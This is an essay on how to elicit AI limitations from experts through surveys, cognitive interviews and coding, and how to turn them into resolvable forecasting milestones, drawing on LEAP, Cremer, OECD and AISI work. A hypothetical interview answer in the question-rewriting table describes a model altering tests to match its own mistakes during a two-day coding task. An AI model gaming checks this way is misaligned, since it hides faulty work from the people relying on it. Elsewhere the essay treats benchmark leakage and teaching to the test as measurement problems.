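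Much of the gap seems to come from who answered. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Among the eight ESPAI respondents with that much experience, the median was 142 years, and among the 69 with less than ten years' experience it was 24. Perhaps most of the progress was recent, so newcomers had seen little except the fast part, or perhaps they overrated what they had seen. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed a similar conflict. Survey respondents who were asked for a date put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, but Hanson's percentages implied centuries.

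AI Impacts could not convert Peter Norvig's reply to Hanson into a percentage. Norvig said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that finding a relevant page was already well beyond human ability in some respects, and that deeper question answering still had far to go. His reply is nevertheless the most useful one for collecting limitations, because he named one. A better version of Hanson's question might therefore leave out the number and ask researchers for something in their subfield that was impossible twenty years ago and is now routine, and something that was impossible then and still is.

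### Testing the questions by cognitive interview

Cognitive interviews are a standard way for survey designers to find out how people interpret a question. A respondent reads a draft question, says aloud what it seems to mean, and keeps talking while working out an answer. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions such as "Can you put the question in your own words?", "What were you counting as a failure?" and "How did you get to 30%?" The aim is to learn about the question, so it doesn't matter at this stage whether the answer is correct.

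A few interviews are likely to reveal the common misreadings. If one person in four misreads a question, five interviews have a 76% chance of including at least one who does, and eight have a 90% chance. A split like the OECD's is even easier to find. If half of all experts would have imagined a narrow system and half a general one, four test interviews would have had an 87.5% chance of revealing both readings before the real ratings began.

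The second OECD workshop was the closest the project came to a test of this kind, but it took place after the first 11 experts had finished. It also relied on discussing the instructions, which is a weaker check than having people think aloud as they answer. All four specialists found the revised exercise clear but still handled the year of preparation differently. People who misread a question usually don't know it, so asking them to paraphrase it helps much more than asking whether it is clear.

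Test respondents should come from each field that will take part, because psychologists and engineers may understand a word like "planning" differently. Including someone from just outside those fields is also useful. The *REAL ML* researchers showed drafts of their tool to six people who knew machine learning but specialised in more sociotechnical fields, hoping they would notice assumptions that machine-learning researchers take for granted. The organisers need new respondents after each round of changes, because anyone who has discussed a question for ten minutes can no longer read it fresh.

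Testing questions matters most for surveys, where nobody can rephrase a question on the spot. It also matters for interviews, because an interviewer and interviewee who each have a clear but different idea of what "reliable" means won't notice the difference.

### Five questions rewritten

The table below gives example questions and guesses at how an AI researcher might answer them in late 2026. Nobody has asked real respondents these questions.

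| Weak question | Likely answer | Rewritten question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will AI never be able to do? | "Really understand cause and effect." | Think of the last time a model failed at something you needed. What did you give it, and what did it produce? | "On Tuesday I asked why our training run had crashed. It blamed the learning rate. The cause was a corrupted file that it had opened twice." |
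| Are models still bad at long tasks? | "Yes, they lose the thread." | What is the longest task you gave a model in the past month? Which model was it, and when did you first have to step in? | "Two days of restructuring code, with the version that came out in November. I stepped in on the second morning, because it was changing the tests to match its mistakes." |
| Why can't AI come up with original ideas? | "It only recombines what it has read." | Has a model suggested any experiments to you this autumn? What became of them? | "It suggested about twenty. We ran three and one worked. Several of the others were already in the literature." |
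| Do models reason, or do they just match patterns? | "They match patterns." | Which problem did you expect a model to solve that it got wrong? What else did you try? | "A rota for 14 people. It failed three times, then got it right when I let it write a program." |
| What would convince you that AI had reached human level? | "I'd know it when I saw it." | You said a model couldn't manage your lab's supplies. What result would make you take that back? | "If it ran the stockroom for three months and made fewer ordering mistakes than our technician does." |

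Without the follow-up to the answer about the rota, the organisers would have recorded a failure of reasoning, even though the model could solve the problem once it had the right tool. The answer about the stockroom is nearly a milestone, although someone would still have to decide what counts as an ordering mistake.

The rewritten questions take longer to answer, so an hour covers fewer of them. They also produce small, particular complaints, and it takes judgment to see whether a corrupted file and a set of altered tests have anything in common. A theory such as "It only recombines what it has read" is at least general, and it might be true. One way to get both incidents and theories is to ask for the incidents first and then for the theory the person thinks explains them.

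### Whether experience is a good guide

An expert's experience is often narrow. The OECD noted that no expert could know every AI application or recent result, and that sometimes only one or two people in a group would know of a system that could do a particular task. Everyone else could honestly report that AI fails at the task and be wrong about the state of the art. This is a good reason to let experts exchange information, as the OECD did by email during the rating period, and to check each complaint with someone who works on that exact problem.

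Experience also goes out of date, and the person may not notice. A researcher who tried a model on her data in March, found it useless and gave up will remember the failure vividly and have no reason to try again, so in December she will still report it in the present tense. Asking for the month exposes the problem but does not solve it. It would be better to retry the failed task during the interview on the best model available, which will often take a few minutes and can show whether changing the wording or tools fixes the failure. A single success doesn't prove that the limitation has gone, because the complaint may have been that the model fails one time in five.

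The OECD results offer some indirect support for asking people about things close to their work. The experts were comfortable with the literacy questions, which resembled benchmarks and applications they already knew, and they mostly agreed about them. They split on the numeracy questions, which they saw as further from the problems AI researchers usually work on. But the numeracy questions also came in more varied formats, which could explain the split instead. The four specialists brought in later also disagreed, although their experience was as relevant as anyone's, and the agreement on literacy doesn't show that the experts' judgments there were accurate.

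Asking researchers to answer from experience is reasonable, but there seems to be no controlled comparison showing that it yields better lists of limitations. Cremer used a single guide. The OECD changed its wording, experts and date together, and the two versions of Hanson's question went to different kinds of people.

A trial would not be hard to run. The organisers could randomly assign researchers to general questions or to questions about recent failures, then write up every limitation in the same style so that judges couldn't tell which version had produced it. Scoring the limitations for detail would almost certainly favour the questions about recent failures, because those questions ask for details. A fairer measure is the share of limitations that show up when someone else tests that month's best models on fresh tasks. If the true shares were 40% for one version and 60% for the other,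 the trial would need about 95 limitations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four limitations per person, that means at least 24 people in each group, and in practice more, because one person's complaints tend to resemble each other.

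## Turning answers into a list of limitations

Twenty-five interviews of 45 minutes each produce almost 19 hours of talk, in which the limitations are mixed with anecdotes, forecasts and opinions about other researchers. To extract them, someone has to code the interviews, which means labelling passages so that similar answers can be grouped and counted. The coder's choices affect every later step. If she merges two complaints into one, the project will have one milestone where it might have had two, and probably nobody will notice.

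### Coding step by step

1. Read each transcript and mark every passage in which the speaker says that AI systems can't do something, or do it unreliably. Note who said it, when, and in answer to which question. People only imply some limitations. For example, a researcher who says she checks every reference a model gives her has probably seen false ones. Mark these passages too, but flag them, because another reader may not see the same implication.
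2. Copy the speaker's exact words into one column of a spreadsheet and write a short paraphrase in the next. If the speaker explains the failure, put the explanation in a third column.
3. Group similar paraphrases without settling the categories in advance. Then write a definition of each group, with one passage that belongs in it and one that nearly does. These definitions make up the codebook.
4. Merge duplicates. It helps to ask whether a single new capability would remove both complaints. Keep the original entries so that someone can undo the merger later.
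5. Give the codebook and some unmarked transcripts to a second coder, with names and employers removed, and have her work alone.
6. Report how often the two coders agreed before they discussed their differences. Then revise any definition that confused them and recode the passages it affects.

A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that current language models could come up with "groundbreaking paradigm shifting ideas", partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. Without clear category definitions, one coder might file this under creativity, because the models lack a certain kind of idea, and another under judging ideas, because of the reason the student gave. The codebook should tell both to code the failure and keep the explanation in its own column.

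The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passages that both coders labelled the same way, but it overstates agreement on rare labels. Suppose two coders search 200 passages for complaints about generalisation. Both find complaints in the same 20 passages, each finds complaints in 10 more where the other doesn't, and neither finds any in the other 160. They agree on 180 of the 200 passages, or 90%, but on only half of the 40 passages where at least one of them found a complaint.

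Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder used the label on 15% of the passages, so *p*ₑ is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Calculating kappa for each label is useful because two coders may agree about hallucination but hardly at all about reasoning. A low value often means that the label's definition is vague, which will make it hard to turn into a milestone.

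It is better to count how many people raise a limitation than how many times it is mentioned. Otherwise, one interviewee who brings up memory nine times will outweigh eight people who each mention planning once.

### Cremer's forty limitations and five disagreements

Cremer's list of 40 limitations includes everything that interviewees explicitly named as a limitation of deep learning. She shortened and anonymised their explanations. She kept each expert's preferred terms and chose not to sort the list into categories, although she recognised that some entries might be the same problem under different names.

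She pointed out, for example, that representation and variable binding overlap. Variable binding is the ability to keep track of which thing plays which role, so that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. Whether people merge the two entries depends on whether they think this ability comes automatically with good internal representations or needs a separate mechanism. Merging therefore requires an opinion about how AI works, which is a good reason to show experts the unmerged list first.

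Some of the 40 entries overlap, so they are not 40 separate obstacles. Cremer expected research to show that the true number was either much smaller, because of these overlaps, or larger, because some limitations were still unknown. Some entries, such as mathematical reasoning, are also now dated.

Cremer then looked for the questions that divided optimists from pessimists. For a theme such as abstraction, she checked whether interviewees used the word, whether each argument leaned optimistic or pessimistic, and whether the text supported the idea that people disagreed because of it. A theme qualified only if both sides used it to argue for opposite conclusions. She reported five:

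- Abstraction: do current neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Generalisation: is the networks' ability to generalise a good reason for optimism about deep learning?
- Explanatory models: is it necessary, possible and feasible to build compact causal models of the environment with deep learning?
- Emergence of planning: is a complex enough environment sufficient for deep learning systems to develop long-term reasoning and planning?
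- Intervention: will deep learning support, and require, learning by acting on a complex, real environment?

These five limitations are not necessarily the most serious. If all 25 interviewees had agreed that deep learning lacked some essential ability, that ability would have failed Cremer's test, because nobody would have argued the other side. A forecaster should draw milestones from the list of 40 and use the five questions to find out why people would date those milestones differently.

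The question about explanatory models combines three questions, so optimists could disagree with it for different reasons. One might say that deep learning can build causal models, and another that intelligence doesn't need them. Cremer heard both kinds of reply from optimists about other gaps, such as grammar. The capability stays on the list, perhaps with an early date, if the first optimist is right, but should come off if the second is. A coder who records only that an optimist disagreed loses this difference.

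Cremer also suggested experiments on these questions, such as testing whether game-playing systems plan or rely on learned rules of thumb, looking for games that only a planner can win, and measuring whether more computing power leads to more abstract representations. The results would help forecasters because people in both camps have already implied that their views depend on them.

### Coding by one person, or by an AI model

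Cremer wrote the interview guide, conducted the interviews, took the notes and did the coding herself. When one person does all of this, an idea formed early can shape every later step. An interviewer who decides during the fifth interview that abstraction is important will probably ask more about it in the sixth, and then find more mentions of it when coding the transcript.

Without a second coder, we can't tell whether another careful reader would have found 30 limitations or 55, or whether intervention would still have been one of the five disagreements. The list of limitations seems more reliable than the list of disagreements, because Cremer included only limitations that people explicitly named. To find the disagreements, she also had to judge which way each argument leaned. She called that part of her work subjective and thought that other people's interpretations would improve it.

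A coder who attended the interviews may know what a speaker meant by a half-finished sentence. Having a second person also code just five of the 25 interviews would have kept this advantage and given readers some idea of the coding error.

Field and colleagues conducted their 25 interviews in August and September 2025. Field developed the codes alone, and the team did not calculate agreement between coders. For one part of the coding, they used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to sort participants by their views on four matters, including whether there was a clear path to automating AI research. Claude read each anonymised transcript in a separate session and could answer "unsure".

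The team's example prompt also asked Claude to provide word-for-word quotations and to note whether the participant had stated the position or only implied it. Both requests are worth copying because they let a person check each decision quickly. Using separate sessions was also sensible because it kept one transcript from influencing how Claude read the next.

The same prompt, however, told Claude what kind of organisation the participant worked for. This may have affected the contrast the study found between optimistic company researchers and more sceptical academics. A coder who knows that a speaker is a professor may read an ambiguous passage as scepticism, and a language model could easily have learned to do the same from its training data. The difference is probably real, because participants described it themselves, but its size is less certain. The team could check by rerunning the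 prompts without the employer type and having a person code the same transcripts. Getting the same answers from a second run of the original prompt wouldn't rule out bias, because Claude could make the same biased judgment each time.

Organisers of large surveys have a strong reason to use AI to code the answers. In the first three surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, according to Murphy and colleagues. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 113 hours just to read them.

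### Creativity, research taste and validation

Field and colleagues asked what might hold back the automation of AI research, and recorded compute (the supply of computing power) as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Both are shortages of inputs, and they belong on a separate list from the things AI systems can't do, because testing a model won't show that its developer is short of chips. The compute label also covered both participants who saw an engineering problem that more scaling would solve and others who saw a physical limit that might prevent explosive growth.

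Answers about research ideas were harder to code. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. But they had different names for what was missing. Many said "creativity" and some said "research taste". Two said that the bottleneck was "validation", because AI could easily produce large numbers of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

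An experiment could help show whether a lack of creativity and poor judgment are the same gap. Researchers could ask a model for 200 ideas and have it rank them, while experts who haven't seen the ranking look for ideas worth pursuing. If the experts find none, the model lacks creativity. If they find five excellent ideas scattered through the model's ranking, it has enough creativity but poor judgment. A model could have either problem without the other, so a list of limitations should have at least two entries for them.

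"Research taste" seems to belong with judgment. One participant, who studies forecasting, used the term for choosing which experiments to run, which is close to what the other two meant by validation. I would not merge taste and validation permanently, though, because validation can also mean checking a result after the experiment, which is often easier than predicting it. A researcher at a leading company said that models had only recently become able to rank their own answers, so part of this gap may already have been closing in 2025. The experiment also has a weakness, because even experienced scientists struggle to recognise an important idea before anyone has tried it.

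*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), drew on expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop to identify eight limitations. One was AI's failure to produce original scientific insights, which most of the experts agreed was a major shortcoming. As evidence, AISI noted that AI agents built to write scientific papers tended to recycle existing ideas or pursue tangential, uninteresting hypotheses. This suggests two different problems, a lack of new ideas and poor judgment about which ideas to pursue. Because AISI put both under one heading, it would be hard to see if AI improved at generating ideas but not at choosing among them, or the reverse.

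### How LEAP turned free text into a forecast

LEAP turned open answers into a forecasting question over two survey waves in summer 2025. In the first wave, organisers asked panelists to name the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025, and then to predict which ones AI experts would name by 2030. Murphy and colleagues defined cognitive limitations as deficiencies that constrain AI's economic value or real-world impact. Their examples were hallucination (presenting false information as fact), short task horizons, and limited metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

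Examples make a question clearer, but they also suggest answers. Two of the examples given to panelists, hallucination and metacognition, reached the final list. A third, short task horizons, did not, at least under that name. Perhaps few panelists repeated it, or the organisers merged it into another category, such as memory.

The organisers also offered ten $200 prizes for the best written answers in the survey. They told panelists that a good way to win was to name an important limitation that few others would mention but many would accept on reflection. This is a good way to draw out unusual answers, but the organisers built the next question from the most common responses, as one of them explained in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), so a prize-winning answer could have been left off the list because it was rare. Organisers who pay for unusual answers should reserve a few places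 on the list for them.

The second wave ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded. They were given seven limitations and forecast what percentage of LEAP's expert panelists would agree, by the end of 2030, that each was a serious limitation of the best AI systems. "Serious" meant that the limitation still constrained the systems' economic value or real-world impact. The organisers plan to ask the panel in January 2031 whether they agree that each limitation remains serious.

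A forecast of 20% therefore means the forecaster expects one panelist in five to still call the limitation serious, not that the limitation has a 20% chance of persisting. Confusion of this kind led to a dispute over another LEAP question. The table gives the experts' forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

| Limitation | What AI systems do badly | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
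|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | Correcting their own errors, knowing when to ask for help, learning after training | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment and robotics | Handling inputs beyond text and vision, moving through the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation | Tasks they haven't trained on | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | Avoiding plausible but false statements | 35% | 20–60% |
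| Shallow reasoning | Causal and logical reasoning outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between systems | Dividing up work and negotiating goals with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | Using information across sessions or long interactions | 20% | 10–40% |

The reasons panelists gave fit the numbers fairly well. Most thought memory was solvable but disagreed about how soon and how completely it would be solved. Few were optimistic about metacognition, and one panelist wrote that solving it would take "serious fundamental advances". The wide range for embodiment reflects a disagreement about timing. Optimists pointed to self-driving cars as proof that machines can already navigate the real world, while others, including a roboticist, said the field had far too little data. The public saw much less difference between the limitations, with medians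 of 25% to 35% for all seven.

The way the organisers grouped the answers may have affected the forecasts. Their full definition of metacognition and continual learning included at least five abilities: correcting errors, questioning assumptions, knowing when to ask for help, knowing how to gain a missing skill, and learning after training. If a panelist in 2031 had an independent 15% chance of finding each of these seriously lacking, the chance of finding at least one lacking would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The five are surely related, so the real effect would be smaller, but a category that covers more abilities is easier to call a serious limitation, and this may account for some of the 55%.

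Some panelists thought that the main obstacle to collaboration between AI systems was a lack of common standards, partly because the systems represent companies with competing interests. A more capable model would not remove that obstacle, so it might have fitted better in LEAP's separate list of barriers to adoption, which included regulation, cost and the difficulty of integrating AI into existing work. LEAP asked about those barriers in the second and third waves, using the same two steps.

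AISI grouped limitations differently from LEAP. Its reliability heading covers both hallucination and poor awareness of what the model knows, which LEAP's experts rated separately at 35% and 55%. Its adaptability heading includes both the use of long contexts and continual learning, while LEAP put memory and continual learning in different categories, with forecasts of 20% and 55%. Using AISI's headings would have hidden these differences. AISI also had separate headings for tasks that take people a long time and for work in messy environments, which have no clear counterparts among LEAP's seven categories.

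Which topics seem to deserve their own heading also changes over time. AAAI (2025), a panel report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, has separate chapters on reasoning, factuality, agents and embodied AI. None of its 17 chapter titles mentions memory or continual learning, although both were on LEAP's list by August. Chapter titles are only a rough guide to opinion in early 2025, because they name areas of research and a chapter can discuss much more than its title suggests.

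LEAP's closed list also leaves out any limitation that nobody noticed in 2025. The organisers could fix this by asking their first open question again in 2030, before showing panelists the seven old categories again.

### How often people name a limitation and how serious it is

The number of people who mention a limitation shows how easily it comes to mind, not how much it matters. In the interviews about automating AI research, five people mentioned data and more than twice as many mentioned compute. But one of the five said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". If he is right, data matters a great deal despite the low count.

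LEAP's question comes closer to measuring severity, but it allows only two answers. A panelist who thinks hallucination costs companies a little money and one who thinks it makes AI useless in hospitals would both agree that it is serious. Even if every panelist agreed, we wouldn't know whether any of them thought the problem was large.

A rating scale keeps more of this information. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) had eight senior biomedical researchers rate possible limits on a scale from insignificant to crucial. All eight identified the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as a critical bottleneck. They doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments, but thought it plausible that AI would greatly speed up writing, reviewing and publishing papers.

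Open interviews might miss a limit like the absorption of new tools, because an expert who is asked what AI can't do will probably talk about AI and not about her colleagues. When everyone rates every item, she has to consider it. But people may rate an item as important just because it is on the list. Eight is also a small sample. Even if only 70% of senior biomedical researchers held this view, all eight people in a random group would hold it about 6% of the time.

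The organisers should therefore record both how many people named each limitation without prompting and how seriously people rated it once they had seen the whole list. They should first follow up on limitations that few people named but many rated as crucial. If only one interviewee thought of a limitation and most of the others then called it crucial, the organisers have probably learned something that a simple count would have missed. If only the person who named a limitation rates it highly, they should ask that person why before dropping it.

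Severity also depends on the event that the organisers want to forecast. They can judge a limitation's severity by asking whether that event could still happen if researchers solved every problem on the list except that one. LEAP moved towards this kind of question in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about which factors will enable or block artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. "Block" is a much stronger word than "serious", and "factors" can include more than cognitive limitations, so a coder would need to separate those limitations from things like chip supply.

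The same survey's definition of AGI also affects which limitations count. It requires a commercially available system to outperform 90% of human professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could therefore qualify as AGI even if embodiment remained a serious limitation.

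## Turning a limitation into a measurable milestone

Suppose an engineer says in an interview that her AI model is fine for a morning's work but "loses track in long projects", and the organisers want to forecast when this will stop being true. Cremer and Whittlestone restated the limitations on their list as capabilities but went no further. To forecast a date for the engineer's limitation, the organisers have to make several more decisions, some of which could move the date by years.

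### From an interview sentence to a question

1. Restate the limitation as a capability, starting from the incident behind the complaint. Suppose the engineer told the model on Monday that a program had to keep working with an old database, and on Thursday the model deleted the code that did this. The missing capability is finishing a software project that takes a skilled developer about 40 hours, while keeping to decisions made at the start, with nobody repeating them. "Has a good memory" would be too broad, and "remembers database requirements" too narrow.
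2. Choose tasks that need the capability. Length alone isn't enough, because some 40-hour projects are really forty short jobs that have little to do with one another. Here, the instructions for each project include ten decisions that matter only near the end. The testers write 200 such projects and keep a second set of 200 sealed.
3. Choose a measure. The testers could report the share of decisions that the system respects, or the share of projects in which it respects all ten. A system that respects each decision 95% of the time, independently, would score 95% on the first measure but only 60% on the second (0.95¹⁰). One forgotten decision was enough to break the engineer's program, so the second measure is closer to her complaint.
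4. Set a threshold, usually from human scores. If 40 developers did five projects each, they would need 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Costs like this may be one reason why Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found a comparison with people in only 32.4% of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed. Suppose the developers complete 90% of the projects. The threshold is then 90%, and it stays there even if later developers do better.
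5. Fix the cost, time, tools and number of attempts. A system that completes 60% of projects on one try would complete 99% if the testers gave it five independent tries and counted the best (1 − 0.4⁵), so only the first attempt counts here. The system may search the web, run code and keep notes, as the developers could. It gets seven days and $3,000 per project, which is what 40 hours of a developer's time would cost at $75 an hour.
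6. Name who reports the result, and who steps in if they don't. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had a person check 100 forecasting questions written by AI. She or he would have cancelled three, all because data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped one set of figures, and in the other two cases the named source didn't publish the figure that the question required.
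7. Set a date, and say what has to happen by then. A company might release a system in December and the testers might not publish its score until February. Here the system has to be on sale by 31 December 2028, and the testers have until 31 March 2029 to report.
8. Say what happens if someone changes or withdraws the test. LEAP's question about FrontierMath offers a good model. Murphy and colleagues named Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, as the reporter. If Epoch AI changes the existing problems, the organisers will try to commission a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody reports a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because the best systems already exceed 90%, the organisers will settle the question with at least three outside experts. They may well need this clause, since scores have already passed 90% and the last deadline is in January 2031.

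An existing measure can save most of this work. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when an AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so panelists who answered late could have known much more than those who answered early.

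The time horizon is only an approximate measure of the engineer's complaint, though, because the later work in an eight-hour task may not depend on anything decided in the first hour.

### When a score settles the threshold

The 200 projects are a sample of all the projects that the testers could have written. If a system would complete 90% of that larger set, the standard error of its score on the sample is

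√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. A score of 88% (176 projects) is therefore less than one standard error below the threshold. A system with a true success rate of exactly 90% would score 88% or lower about 20% of the time, so a score of 88% does not settle whether the system has reached 90%. Luck can also work the other way, since a system with a true rate of 88% would score 90% or higher slightly more than 20% of the time.

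To settle the yes-or-no question, the organisers can say in advance that the observed score decides. A score of 88% then means no, even though another 200 projects might have given a different answer. Alternatively, they can require a score that a system would rarely reach by luck. With 200 projects, the minimum would be 188 successes, or 94%, because a system with a true rate of 90% would do this well less than 5% of the time. However, under this stricter rule, a system with a true rate of 92%, which is better than the developers, would fall short about 82% of the time.

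Writing more projects reduces the standard error only slowly, and it would take 900 to bring it down to one point. The formula also assumes that the projects are independent. If the testers built them from 20 existing programs, ten from each, and results within a program had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 2.1 to about 3.5 points.

Few published benchmarks give forecasters this information. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

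With the stricter rule, the engineer's complaint becomes this question:

> By 31 March 2029, will the testers report that an AI system on sale by 31 December 2028 completed at least 188 of the 200 projects on its first attempt? A project is complete if the finished program passes every hidden check, including the checks on the ten decisions. The system may search the web, run code and keep notes, but it may not have human help. It may use up to seven days and $3,000 per project. If there is evidence that projects have leaked, only a score on the sealed set counts. If the testers publish no valid score, three named engineers will run the test. If they can't, the organisers will cancel the question.

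Asking people to forecast the highest score itself may also be useful. Someone who predicts 93% and someone who predicts 40% would both answer "no", even though they expect very different systems.

### Does passing the test mean the limitation has gone?

Construct validity is how well a test score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A poor match between any of these parts and the next can make a high score misleading. For example, language models solved Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles meant to test common sense, but many researchers remained unconvinced that the models had common sense.

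Whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is meant to test. Suppose a system passes the 40-hour test by writing the ten decisions in a file and rereading it every hour. The engineer would be satisfied, because her program would still work on Thursday. But a psychologist who had complained that machines lack anything like human memory could fairly say that the limitation remained. Organisers who had merged these two complaints during coding would now disagree about whether reaching the milestone showed that the limitation was gone.

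A system can also fail the test for reasons other than losing track. For example, it may remember the old database but be unable to write the code to connect to it. The testers can check by splitting each project into short jobs and attaching the relevant decision to each one. A system that does the short jobs but fails the whole project is probably losing track, while failure on the short jobs too points to weak programming. Bean and colleagues recommend such controls and give output format as an example of an unrelated obstacle. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, which some models struggle to produce.

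The choice of tasks can be misleading too. One example in the review is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, the decisions in our 200 projects never change, whereas the engineer's colleagues probably change their minds every week. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% relied at least partly on data that were easy to get.

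The best check is to go back to the people who complained. The organisers could find 20 engineers who had said that AI loses track, give them a system that passed the test, and ask a month later if they would still say so. If 15 would, the test has missed part of what they were complaining about. Checks this direct seem to be rare. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and the reviewers accepted as evidence even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better. The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a version of kappa averaged 0.52).

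### An earlier conversion, from bottlenecks to job ratings

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) turned perceived limitations into numbers on a much larger scale. They started with three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. To measure how much each occupation depends on these abilities, they chose nine variables from O*NET, a US government database that rates what occupations demand of workers. For example, finger dexterity represented manipulation, originality represented creative intelligence, and negotiation represented social intelligence. O*NET illustrates its manual dexterity scale with tasks that range from screwing in a light bulb to performing open-heart surgery.

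At a workshop in Oxford, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each as automatable or not. A statistical model learned how these labels related to the nine variables, then estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 70% made up 47% of US employment.

The main objection is that Frey and Osborne treated each occupation as a single unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, argued that people with the same job title do different things, and that many of them do some tasks that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, for instance, but only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her co-authors estimated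 from workers' own reports of their tasks, collected in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, that only 9% of US jobs had a probability of automation above 70%.

The objection is strong, since analyzing individual jobs instead of occupations cut the headline figure by four-fifths. But both studies estimated what machines could do at some unspecified time, perhaps within a decade or two according to Frey and Osborne, so no later event could settle which estimate was closer. The O*NET ratings can't show progress either, because they describe what a job demands of people, and a surgeon needs the same dexterity even when robots improve.

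### How milestones fail

Test items can leak into training data and inflate scores. A system that could complete 80% of new projects and every project it had seen before would score 90% if half of the test had leaked. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old material makes leaks more likely, and 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some items from earlier benchmarks. Comparing scores on public and sealed items can reveal a leak, but only if the sealed set is large. If a system scored 90% on 150 public projects and 80% on 50 sealed ones, the gap could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about six points. This is why we propose sealing a full second set of 200, even though it doubles the work of writing the test.

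Sealing the test set does not prevent training to the test. A company might generate thousands of practice projects, each with ten decisions that matter at the end, and its system might learn to look for exactly ten. It would then do equally well on public and sealed projects and still forget what the engineer said on Monday. Adding some unannounced projects of a different kind, such as planning a conference, helps.

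Faulty items usually lower scores. If 6% of the projects have a broken check that rejects correct programs, a system that completes 95% of the others will score about 89% and miss a 90% threshold. The human scores can help identify faulty projects, because a project that every developer fails probably has a fault. A very high score on a test with known faults is suspicious, since the system may have memorised the wrong answers.

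A threshold can also be too low to resolve the complaint. Completing half of all 40-hour projects would be impressive, but the engineer would still have to check every one. The easiest way to avoid this is to ask her, before setting the threshold, what failure rate would let her stop checking. If she says one in 50, matching the developers' 90% is only an intermediate milestone, because she would still have to check the work.

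Wording is harder to fix because each reader thinks the meaning is obvious. Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, even though the organisers had vetted their questions extensively. The Forecasting Research Institute found a subtler problem in a question about sales of "AI-discovered" drugs. Forecasters who gave high numbers mostly read the term broadly, while those who gave low numbers tended to ask whether older, narrower tools counted. Their forecasts therefore differed partly because they interpreted the term differently.

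The organisers can find such problems before the survey by making up five borderline outcomes and asking two people to settle each one independently. For example, the two might have to decide whether a system completed the project if it kept all ten decisions but asked a human for a password. Even careful screening leaves some bad questions. Bosse and colleagues kept only 1,499 of the 14,073 questions their system drafted, yet expert forecasters who looked at 149 of those rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically cancelled about 8% of them.

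### Scores, events and votes

A benchmark score is usually the easiest way to settle a question, and it shows how far off a forecast was. In Epoch AI's survey on 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. A yes-or-no question with a threshold of 85% would have counted the first forecast as wrong without showing that it was only about seven points too high. Scores are weak on validity, since nobody outside the field cares about SWE-bench Verified for its own sake.

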